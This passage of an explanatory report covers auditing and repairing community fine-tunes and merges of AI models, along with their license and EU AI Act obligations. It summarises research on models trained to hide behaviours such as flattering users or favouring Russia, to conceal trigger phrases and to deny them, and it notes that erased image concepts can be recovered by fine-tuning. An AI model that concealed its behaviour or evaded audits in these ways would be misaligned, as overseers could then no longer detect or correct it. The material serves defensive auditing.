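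The method couldn't find the trigger, however. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger code, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. The adapters also failed on fine-tunes made with other kinds of training. One that had learned to name hidden topics scored 1.25, barely above the minimum, on fine-tunes trained on news stories. Community fine-tunes are far more varied than either set, so this version of the method would probably not work on them.

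### Activation oracles

An activation oracle, the kind of model Zhou and Rodolà used in their merging experiments, answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by training a LoRA on about a million examples. The oracle receives a question along with activations v from the model under test. It adds them to its own activations h at placeholder positions in the question:

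h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This scales v to the length of h, so the oracle uses v's direction but not its original length. The output is an answer in ordinary language.

The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time on 20 models trained to hide one, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on fine-tunes trained half on bad advice and half on ordinary chat, giving it activation differences like those used in Minder and colleagues' method. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, enough to name the subject of the advice but not to recognize that the advice was bad. An oracle for an 8-billion-weight model took 10 GPU hours to train, and it works on other fine-tunes of the same base without more training.

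Activation oracles often give unreliable answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that public oracles gave answers too vague to check, and invented details when pressed for specifics. In a post with nearly the same title, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) describe a model working on a problem about arranging plates. The oracle's answer correctly mentioned arrangements, but then referred to the letters in "BANANA", which were unrelated to the problem.

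An oracle can also appear to read a model's internal state when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) calls for experiments that rule this out. In one such test, researchers train a model on facts about invented people, then give it only a name, so the text doesn't contain the answer. On Karvonen and colleagues' version of this test, their oracles for open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the same models without oracle training.

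In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made the oracles' answers less vague and reduced invented details by using better training data and activations from several layers. As a simple safeguard, they also asked the same question ten times and accepted only answers that came up at least eight times. In a test with secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but produced an accepted answer in only 19.4 percent of cases. A company could reasonably use such answers as leads to check with ordinary prompts.

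### Tests on models with hidden behaviors

The tools' success rates are hard to compare because each team used its own models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the tools on the same 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and had been trained further not to confess it. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version through chat, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behavior. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

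| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words were already written | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

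A second language model wrote a large and varied set of inputs for the last three techniques. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, these techniques were no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Tools that look inside the model, including activation oracles, helped mainly with versions trained on documents describing their behavior. They made little difference with versions trained on example conversations, and on the hardest of those, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Community fine-tunes usually learn from examples, such as stories and chats, so they resemble the harder group. But they are rarely trained not to confess, which should make them easier to audit. Chatting with a model was enough to reliably find behaviors that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery.

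In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended Goel and colleagues' method to larger models and more kinds of behavior. An investigator with their adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time on the same 56 models. They report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' own best result was 58.0 percent, so the adapter's lead may be very small. When Shenoy, Yang and colleagues questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 correctly described their hidden behavior at least once.

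The adapter often reports behaviors that a model doesn't have, especially ones from its own training. It is also worse at detecting behaviors that were already in the base model when the adapter was trained. In tests of two such behaviors, correct reports fell from 22 to 8 percent for one and from 26 to 10 percent for the other. A company that relied on the adapter might blame a community fine-tune for a behavior the model doesn't have, or miss one that came from the base model.

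### Rare triggers and untested subjects

Auditors mostly find the behaviors they thought to test for. Petri's standard scenarios largely concern sabotage, and in an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators who read Petri transcripts asked many of their questions about ideas such as self-preservation. They identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for investigators who only chatted with the model.

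Behavior tied to a rare phrase is even harder to find. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, a test of 300 typical prompts has a 3 percent chance of including it. The standard comparison can expose such behavior if it happens to vary the trigger. Swapping men's names for women's would quickly expose Dubiński and colleagues' model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, but not a model whose trigger is a meaningless string of characters.

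Tools that look inside the model can help here, since Goel and colleagues' adapter identified hidden topics without the trigger. If a company learned this way that a story model had a hidden behavior involving basketball, it could reject the component or ask its maker about the training data, even without knowing what triggers the behavior. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because these tools often miss even behaviors that researchers planted for them to find.

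### Published company audits

It is unclear whether any company has published a full audit of this kind for a community component. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's goblins covered only its own models, and the results Latitude published for MythoMax were about players' preferences and empty replies, not inherited behavior.

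## Removing an inherited behavior

The most thorough remedy, for a company that has traced a behavior to one component, is to rebuild the model without it. If the company can't do that, it can change the finished weights by arithmetic or further training, or leave them alone and hide the behavior with prompts and filters. After any of these remedies, it should repeat the tests that exposed the behavior, because most of them work on some models and fail on others.

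### Rebuilding without the component

To rebuild a merge, the company deletes one model from the recipe, adjusts the remaining shares and reruns the merging program. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, needed three to four minutes on one data-center GPU to merge models with about 8 billion weights.

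Most of the work in removing a component from a merge comes from repeating the steps that followed it. If the company trained the old merge further, it has to repeat that training on the new one. The component may also be several merges deep. To remove Spring Dragon from Tiefighter, someone would have to rebuild Slerpeno, then Xwin-MLewd, then Tiefighter, and would need a full recipe for each.

Rebuilding the merge without a component also removes the useful behavior it was added for. A company that drops a role-play model because its replies are flirtatious also loses the model's lively dialogue, and a substitute trained on similar chats may well produce just as many flirtatious replies.

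If the behavior came from training data, the company can clean the data and retrain the model. Latitude did this in 2021, but the unsafe passages continued. Cleaning removes only what the person or program doing it recognizes, and a model can pick up some traits from text that never mentions them.

Another option is to add examples of the desired behavior to the training data. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) tested this on models that had become less safe during ordinary fine-tuning. Training Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. With safety examples in the training data, the rate was 12.5 percent, and accuracy in mathematics was 77.4 instead of 78.2 percent. But for Llama 2 7B trained on biomedical questions, adding safety examples lowered the rate only from 12.5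 to 12.2 percent.

### Subtracting a weight difference

For a linear merge, subtracting a component's weight difference has the same effect as rebuilding the merge without that component. In the three-weight example, a merge of 70 percent A and 30 percent B has the weights (1.22, 2.18, 0.14), and B's difference is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). Subtracting 0.3 times that difference gives (1.28, 2.00, 0.14), which is exactly the base model plus 70 percent of A's difference. With TIES or DARE, the result is approximate.

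Often no available component contains the unwanted trait and little else. The company can then make one:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on examples of the unwanted behavior.
2. Calculate the copy's weight difference, τ_trait.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the product's model: θ_new = θ − λτ_trait.
4. Try several values of λ, and measure both the behavior and the skills the model should keep.

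In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker result for subtraction on a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Subtraction lowered the toxicity score on the ToxiGen test only from 79.1 to 73.1, and the average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 31.5.

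Nearby abilities suffer because the difference holds everything the copy learned. A model trained on toxic comments also learns to write informal English about everyday subjects, and subtraction takes some of that away along with the insults. Damirchi and colleagues therefore separate what the toxic copy learned from what other fine-tunes learned too. If W is the toxic difference in one layer, and P is a matrix that keeps only the directions it shares with the other fine-tunes, they subtract

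W_unique = W − PW

They identified the shared directions by comparing the toxic copy with seven published fine-tunes on subjects such as physics and ancient Rome. Subtracting only the unique part lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1, and the average on the other tests stayed above 34. The results were worse with fewer fine-tunes, so the method needs enough unrelated models with the same base.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the extra fine-tuning. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, average its activations under each prompt, and convert the difference into a small change to the weights. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B by instructing it to make things up, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how much they made up. Subtracting this change from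 the weights lowered the score from 97.5 to 1.9 without reducing the model's scores in general knowledge or mathematics.

Removing several traits at once is harder. Perin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to produce weight differences for malice, fabrication and flattery. When they subtracted all three from Llama, its mathematics score fell from 77.1 to 32.9. Their own method avoided this loss on Llama but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by about 9 points.

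The traits also overlapped. On Qwen, subtracting the change for making things up cut the flattery score from 64.7 to 6.6. Less flattery is unlikely to be a problem, but a company that tries to remove flirting from a story model could also remove its warmth. The traits in these tests came from prompts, so it is still unclear how well the method removes a habit that a community fine-tune has trained into the weights.

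### Merging toward a safer model

When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, merging it with a model that still refuses can restore them. Hammoud and colleagues did this by using safety questions to search for the mixing weights, but there are simpler methods.

The simplest method is to average the fine-tune's weights with those of its base model, provided that the base refuses harmful requests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that this worked best when the fine-tune's share was about 50 to 60 percent. Keeping roughly half of the fine-tune's changes preserved its new skills but removed most of the harmful behavior. Two other merging methods, SLERP and DARE, were much less effective. For a medical fine-tune of Llama 3 8B, plain averaging reduced the rate of harmful answers from 38.9 percent to 4.1 percent,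 while the other two reduced it only to about 24 percent.

MergeAlign, a method from Thakkar and colleagues, uses task arithmetic to add two sets of weight differences, at full size, to a base model without chat training. One set comes from a model specialized in medicine or finance and the other from the official chat version, so the merged model can gain refusals that the specialized model never learned.

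SafeMERGE changes only some layers of a LoRA. It also needs a second LoRA trained on safety examples, which a company can reuse for other fine-tunes. For each layer:

1. Subtract the weights of the untuned base from those of the chat model. The result, V, is what chat and safety training changed.
2. Let ΔW be the fine-tune's change to the layer. Calculate the cosine ρ between ΔW and CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. A low value means that the fine-tune moved the layer away from the directions of chat training.
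3. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe comes from the safety LoRA.
4. Otherwise leave the layer as it is.

The table shows results for all three methods. They used different test questions, so the rows don't show which method is best.

| Method | Model and subject | Task score before | Task score after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
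|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the base | Llama 3 8B, medical advice | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Average with the base | Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| MergeAlign | Llama 3 8B, medicine | 61.4 | 61.3 | 32.2% | 0.3% |
| MergeAlign | Llama 3 8B, finance | 74.5 | 74.1 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| SafeMERGE | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 78.2 | 78.5 | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| SafeMERGE | Llama 2 7B, biomedicine | 72.6 | 72.2 | 12.5% | 8.1% |

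The task scores hardly change, but some of them are averages of scores that changed more. MergeAlign's finance model gained almost 9 points on one financial test and lost about 7 on another. The method made a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

Averaging can also reduce accuracy more than Farn's team found. Djuhera and colleagues tested a closely related method, which merges the fine-tune with a chat model. Accuracy fell from 72.6 to 64.5 percent for the biomedical Llama 2 and from 77.0 to 65.7 percent for a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics.

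These methods aim to restore refusals, not to remove a stock phrase or a sexualized default. Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's might also remove these, because it shrinks every change the fine-tune made, but Farn and colleagues tested only safety and task skills. Averaging can't remove a behavior that the base model already has.

Restored refusals may also be unwelcome. When someone asked the medical model how to make a walkway slippery, it gave instructions before MergeAlign and a safety warning afterward. Such a warning could be a nuisance in a story app, and none of the tests in the table covered fiction.

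### Erasing a concept from an image model

Concept erasure trains an image model to stop drawing something, such as nudity, a painter's style or a kind of object. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a procedure whose core is typical of one family of methods:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and train a second copy.
2. Generate pictures of the concept, such as guns, and add noise to them.
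3. Have the frozen copy predict the noise in each picture twice, once with a prompt that names the concept and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the predictions is the effect of the name.
4. Calculate a target in the opposite direction: ε* = ε(empty) − λ[ε(gun) − ε(empty)].
5. Train the second copy to predict ε* when the prompt mentions a gun.

Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.5 at one point in a picture with the empty prompt and 0.8 with "gun". With λ = 1, the target is 0.5 − (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2. After training, the word "gun" moves the picture away from guns.

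Such training depends on the concept's name. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) reports that common methods often block only prompts close to those used in training, and proposes subtracting a weight difference instead, which doesn't depend on any prompt. This weakness matters for inherited defaults because a customer who gets an unrequested nude probably typed "woman", not "nude", and a portrait app can't erase "woman".

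Erased concepts can also return. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless images without the erased concepts. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often four of the models still drew the erased celebrities, and how often they produced unsafe pictures from prompts about self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

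| Erasure method | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Unsafe pictures, before further training | Unsafe pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

UCE's erasures lasted best through further training. UCE uses a formula to edit the weights that connect the prompt to the picture, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a general term such as "a person". This works well for names but less well for diffuse concepts such as violence. Further training barely raised the rate of unsafe pictures from the UCE-edited model, but that rate was already 65 percent beforehand.

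Very little further training can bring back an erased concept. After MACE erased ten celebrities from an image model, the model began generating them again within 20 training steps. Some models also drew erased objects that weren't in the prompt, such as a car when the prompt was for an airplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model in which erasure suppresses certain directions in the weights. Later training that moves the weights partly along those directions restores some of the erased concept, even if the new pictures are unrelated to it.

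More recently, Li and colleagues confirmed the problem by erasing guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuning it on four pictures of a dog. When they used ESD for the erasure, the model's rate of drawing guns rose from 2 to 24 percent after one kind of fine-tuning and to 6 percent after training a LoRA. On one set of prompts designed to get around the erasure, the LoRA raised the rate from 20 to 60 percent, but on a second set the rate fell.

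The paper's own method, SHACE, leaves 30 parts of the network unchanged during erasure because ordinary fine-tuning hardly alters them. With this protection, the rate rose only from 0 to 6 percent after the first kind of fine-tuning, compared with 34 percent without it. SHACE doesn't guarantee that the erasure will last if someone trains the model on pictures of guns.

Erasure can also worsen a model's pictures of other subjects. Suriyakumar's team couldn't erase more than one fictional character without badly harming the model's ability to draw others. A company that uses erasure should therefore erase as little as possible, do it after all other training, and test again whenever it adds a LoRA or merges the model.

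### Retraining against stock phrases

A stock phrase is easier to remove than a visual default because a program can recognize it exactly. The Antislop method of Paech and colleagues uses this to produce its own training data:

1. List the words and phrases that the model overuses.
2. Have the model write stories. Whenever it completes a listed phrase, go back to the phrase's first token, make that token less likely and choose again.
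3. Save the text up to that point, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya".
4. Train a LoRA to prefer the alternatives.

In the last step, y_c is the model's score for an alternative and y_r its score for the rejected token. Training reduces

ln(1 + e^(m − (y_c − y_r)))

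for each alternative, and stops pushing once the alternative leads by the margin m. Two more terms penalize changes to the scores, with a stricter penalty for tokens that are neither rejected nor alternatives. These limits matter. When Paech's team removed the stopping rule, the model's writing score collapsed from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100.

With the limits in place, Gemma 3 12B used the phrases on a 2,000-phrase list 92 percent less often, and its writing score rose slightly to 68.9. With an 8,000-phrase list, the reduction was 83 percent. DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced use of the phrases on the longer list by about 81 percent, but the writing score fell to 54.6.

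The method does some harm even when it works well. With 2,000 phrases, Gemma's score for very long stories fell from 51.3 to 47.5, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 3 points. Llama 3.3 70B began producing repetitive text, so Paech's team had to train only the final layer, and the reduction was only 66 percent. Language models graded the writing, so human readers might judge it differently.

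Sun and colleagues' paraphrasing test suggests that much of the model's style would remain even without the listed phrases.

### Hiding the behavior with prompts and filters

The remaining remedies leave the tendency in the weights. A negative prompt lists what an image program should avoid, such as "nudity". At each step of generation, the program compares the model's predictions for the customer's prompt and the negative prompt, and moves the picture away from the negative one. Concept erasure trains a model toward a similar target, but a negative prompt affects only the picture being generated.

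A system prompt can tell a text model to avoid a behavior, as when OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins. The prompt is quick and easy to change. But Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and can make it use them more.

A company can also intervene while the model is running. Antislop's second step works without the training and removed every listed phrase, but it cut generation speed by 69 percent with 1,000 phrases and by 96 percent with 8,000. Another technique, steering, adjusts the model's activations during each reply. In Perin's tests, steering lowered Llama's invention score only from 97.5 to 79.1, a much smaller drop than changing the weights produced.

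If an app makes 100,000 pictures a day and 4 percent of them are bad, an output filter that catches 90 percent of the bad ones still lets 400 through each day. The company also has to pay to replace the pictures the filter blocks, some of which are harmless.

An output filter can be enough when the company runs the model on its own servers, controls the prompts, and can recognize the fault in a single output. For example, a filter may be enough for a stock phrase in a story game, where an occasional miss does little harm. A rare but serious fault, such as dangerous medical advice, needs a deeper fix, with the filter as a backup.

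Filters are poor at correcting faults that appear only across many outputs. If an app makes nearly every woman look 24, each portrait may be acceptable by itself, so the filter has nothing to block.

Hiding the behavior with a system prompt or filter is not enough when the company passes on the weights, whether by publishing them, installing them on a customer's computer or supplying them for another merge. The recipient may not get the prompt or filter, and can remove them anyway. Developers who rent access to a model and write their own system prompts have a similar problem. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that even filtered text can pass the disposition to another model trained on it.

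Changing the weights before passing them on is safer, but further training can undo the change. A company that publishes a repaired model should therefore state which behavior it removed and how, so others know what to test for after they fine-tune or merge the model.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild or retrain | A known component or faulty data | The component's good traits; repeated training | Another component or the base has the same behavior |
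| Subtract a weight difference | A trait that one can isolate | Related skills, especially with several traits | The difference contains more than the trait |
| Merge toward safety | Missing refusals | Usually little, but up to 11 points of accuracy | The safer model has the fault too, or the merge damages skills |
| Erase a concept | Something a prompt names | Damage to similar pictures | Unnamed defaults remain; later training restores the concept |
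| Retrain against stock phrases | Phrases one can list | A few points on some tests | The wider style remains |
| Prompts and filters | Visible faults in a hosted product | Slower or blocked outputs | The behavior returns without them |

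## What licenses require of fine-tunes, merges and products

A company that builds on a community model needs permission to use every model that went into it, and each model's license grants that permission on certain conditions. Someone who fine-tunes or merges models can pass on only the rights they received, so the conditions add up from one generation to the next. If the license of one model in a merge forbids commercial use, the merge's maker can't allow it, even by releasing the merge under a more permissive license.

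### OpenRAIL-M

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) from CompVis, a German research group that helped develop the model. The license is free, allows commercial use and lets people publish altered versions, but it forbids certain uses, such as exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model must supply a copy of the license, keep the copyright notices and mark any files they changed. The use restrictions also "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that covers the model or a derivative. SDXL's license, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, has the same clause.

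The license counts a hosted service as distribution, so a portrait app has to include the license's restrictions in its terms of service even though its customers never receive the weights. The license also treats a model as a derivative if it was trained on the licensed model's output to perform similarly, even if it contains none of that model's weights.

The lawyer Mitchell (2023) points out in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that the clause requires people to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it leaves unclear who could. If an app's customer breaks a restriction, the app company can act under its own terms. It is harder to tell whether the hobbyist who made the underlying merge or the developers of Stable Diffusion could act.

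### Llama's naming and attribution duties

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) also allows commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need a separate license. A company whose product contains Llama 4 or a derivative must display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the app or in its documentation. Anyone who distributes the weights must include the agreement and a short copyright notice, and all users must follow Meta's use policy.

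A new model made from Llama 4 must have "Llama" at the beginning of its name, and so must any distributed model that was trained on Llama 4's output. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Qwen on stories generated by Llama 4 and distributes the result would have to call it something like "Llama-Storyteller".

These duties help customers identify the base model, but they don't require a company to name the fine-tunes or merges in between.

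Under Meta's use policy, individuals living in the European Union and companies based there have no rights to the multimodal models in Llama 4. People in the EU may still use products that contain these models. For example, a hobbyist in Berlin has no right to fine-tune one, but may use an American app built on someone else's fine-tune.

### Non-commercial image models

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers several Flux image models. Its restrictions "also apply to any Derivative you create", so a hobbyist can't allow commercial use of a fine-tune of these models by giving it a different license. The license also excludes use "in direct interactions with or that has impact on end users", which generally rules out even a free app.

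The rules for pictures are less clear. One clause lets people use them "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)", except where the license expressly prohibits it. But another forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". The specific permission for pictures probably prevails, though an illustrator who runs the model at home and sells the pictures can't be sure. Users asked about this in June 2025, in a discussion titled *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*.

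A company can avoid the restriction by buying a license, which lets it run a Flux [dev] model and derivatives such as LoRAs in its app, according to Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing*. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require the company to report how much it uses the model. When the license ends, the company must delete the model and its derivatives, which would include the company's own fine-tunes. The license covers only Black Forest Labs' rights, so a company that wants to use a hobbyist's Flux LoRA still needs the hobbyist's permission.

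Models in one family can have different licenses. Black Forest Labs released the smaller version of FLUX.2 [klein] under Apache 2.0 and the larger one under its non-commercial license. If a LoRA's page describes it only as "for FLUX.2 klein", readers can't tell from that description whether a product may use the LoRA.

### Permissive licenses

Licenses such as Apache 2.0, MIT and BSD-3-Clause let people use, change and sell a model for any purpose. Their main condition is that anyone who redistributes the model must include the license text and keep the copyright and attribution notices.

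Most uploaders of permissively labeled models don't supply the documents their licenses require. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8 percent of 4,077 such models on Hugging Face lacked the full license text, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used models with both, only 5.75 percent kept the notice. They argue that this makes reuse legally uncertain, though the practical risk seems small when the uploader owns the whole model and clearly meant to share it.

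A permissive label on a model derived from a restricted one is a bigger problem. FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is labeled Apache 2.0, although it is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) used the model and followed Meta's license as well as Apache 2.0. A company would be wise to do the same.

### Civitai's permission settings

On Civitai, the person who uploads a model also chooses permissions for it:

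- **Credit:** whether people may use the model without crediting its creator.
- **Sale of images:** whether they may sell the pictures they make with it.
- **Paid generation:** whether Civitai's own generator may run the model and, separately, whether other paid services may.
- **Sale of the model:** whether others may sell the model itself.
- **Derivatives:** whether people may share merges that contain it.
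- **Change of license:** whether those merges may have different permissions.

The paid-generation settings matter most to a company. For instance, the creator of a LoRA for spaceship control rooms lets people sell images and run the LoRA in Civitai's generator, but not on other paid services.

Suppose a hobbyist merges three SDXL checkpoints with these invented settings:

| Permission | Model A | Model B | Model C | Merge |
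|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without credit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sell images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run in Civitai's generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run on other paid services | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sell the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Share merges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give merges different permissions | Yes | No | No | No |

The safe rule is that a use is allowed only if all three creators allow it. People can sell pictures from this merge if they credit B's creator, and they can run it in Civitai's generator. A company can't run it in its own paid portrait app, because C's creator doesn't allow that. The company could ask C's creator for permission or rebuild the merge from A and B. If any of the three creators had forbidden merges, the hobbyist couldn't have shared this one.

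In the last row, B and C both require merges to keep their permissions, but those permissions differ on credit and paid services. If "keep" means the permissions must be identical, no merge of B and C can satisfy both creators. If it means the merge must be at least as strict as each of them, the last column works. The second reading is more practical, but a yes-or-no setting can't show which one a creator meant.

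SDXL's use restrictions apply to the merge too. CompVis's license lets people add "additional or different license terms" to their modifications, as long as they keep the original use restrictions. It therefore doesn't support the argument, made by some users online, that people can ignore Civitai's commercial limits because the base model's license allows commercial use.

Some creators write their own terms. The Civitai user Ashen3 lets people sell images but requires a paid license for merging, fine-tuning or running an image service. Others withhold the weights. Civitai's *Introducing Usage Control* (2025) announced that creators could block downloads of a model and restrict it to the site's own generator. This stops companies from quietly copying the weights, but it also stops outsiders from examining them.

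### How often terms get lost

A model's license terms can change or disappear on the way to a derivative or an application, which researchers call license drift. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that loads any of 9,112 popular models, and found 362,424 links between a model and a software project where they could classify both licenses. By their rules, 35.5 percent of these links conflicted with the model's license. Projects kept AI-specific licenses, a group that includes OpenRAIL and Llama's, only 0.4 percent of the time.

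The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on the rules used to judge license compatibility. A compatibility table from the European Commission, which doesn't account for AI-specific terms, gave 3.2 percent. A project's MIT label may apply only to the project's own code. The study searched for code that loads a model by name, so many of the projects probably don't contain the model's weights at all. The study is better evidence that projects rarely mention a model's terms than that a third of them broke those terms.

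*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by the same group, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where all three had a known license, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time, while every category with stricter obligations survived less than 7 percent of the time. AI-specific licenses survived from model to application 4.2 percent of the time. Only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so these chains may not be typical. Both studies looked at public software projects, and closed commercial products may preserve license terms more or less often.

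In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 908,449 models on Hugging Face that had a declared parent or child.

| How the new model was made | Parents without a license | New models without a license | Restrictive license replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Adapter, such as a LoRA | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Merging | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
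| Quantization | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

People who publish LoRAs and merges mostly leave the license out, while those who fine-tune are the most likely to replace a strict license with a loose one. Han and colleagues suspect that people who put money and data into a fine-tune wrongly believe the result is entirely theirs.

The merge NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 lists three parents but has been traced to 19 ancestors. Two of those ancestors have licenses that forbid commercial use. One of the two is by Undi95, who also made a component of Tiefighter. A company that read only the merge's own page could miss both restrictions.

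*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found a similar drift toward permissive licenses. Google's Gemma license, for example, restricts sexual chatbots, but Gemma derivatives with a different license most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restriction. A company could therefore choose a Gemma fine-tune for a romance app because of its MIT label and unknowingly break Google's terms. The wrong label also removes a clue to the model's lineage, which matters because many models have no record of their parents.

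### What licenses leave out

These licenses set out what people may do with a model but don't describe how it behaves. A model can comply with all of them and still generate undressed images of women who asked for a business portrait. OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice applies equally to a careful medical model and to a story model that invents diseases. Warnings about a particular model's behavior, such as the one about Psyfighter's medical fiction, appear on its page only if its maker chooses to write them.

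The licenses also put the risk on the user. CompVis, Meta and Black Forest Labs supply their models "AS IS", without warranty. Black Forest Labs also requires users to cover its losses from claims over pictures they generate. If a hobbyist's LoRA made a Flux-based app produce a harmful picture of someone, the app company could owe money to Black Forest Labs as well as to that person.

An inherited behavior might still break a license. OpenRAIL-M forbids any use that "has the effect of discriminating" against people based on legally protected characteristics, intended or not. Somebody could argue that this clause covers an app that sexualizes women but not men. The FLUX license requires users either to filter out unlawful content or to review pictures before passing them on. That requirement could cover some unrequested nudes but not a milder bias.

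### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which are products that may contain such models. The Act calls the company legally responsible for a model or system its provider. Guidelines from July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version.

The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or pictures or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify such a model become providers only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, their duties are limited to the modification. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they can't find out or estimate the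 original figure, they use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risks.

Hobbyists come nowhere near these thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. For the version with 13 billion weights, the base of Tiefighter and MythoMax, that gives about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, just enough to count as general-purpose. To exceed a third of that, someone would have to fine-tune the model on about 670 billion tokens. Even CodeLlama's 500 billion would fall short, and a merge takes almost no computing.

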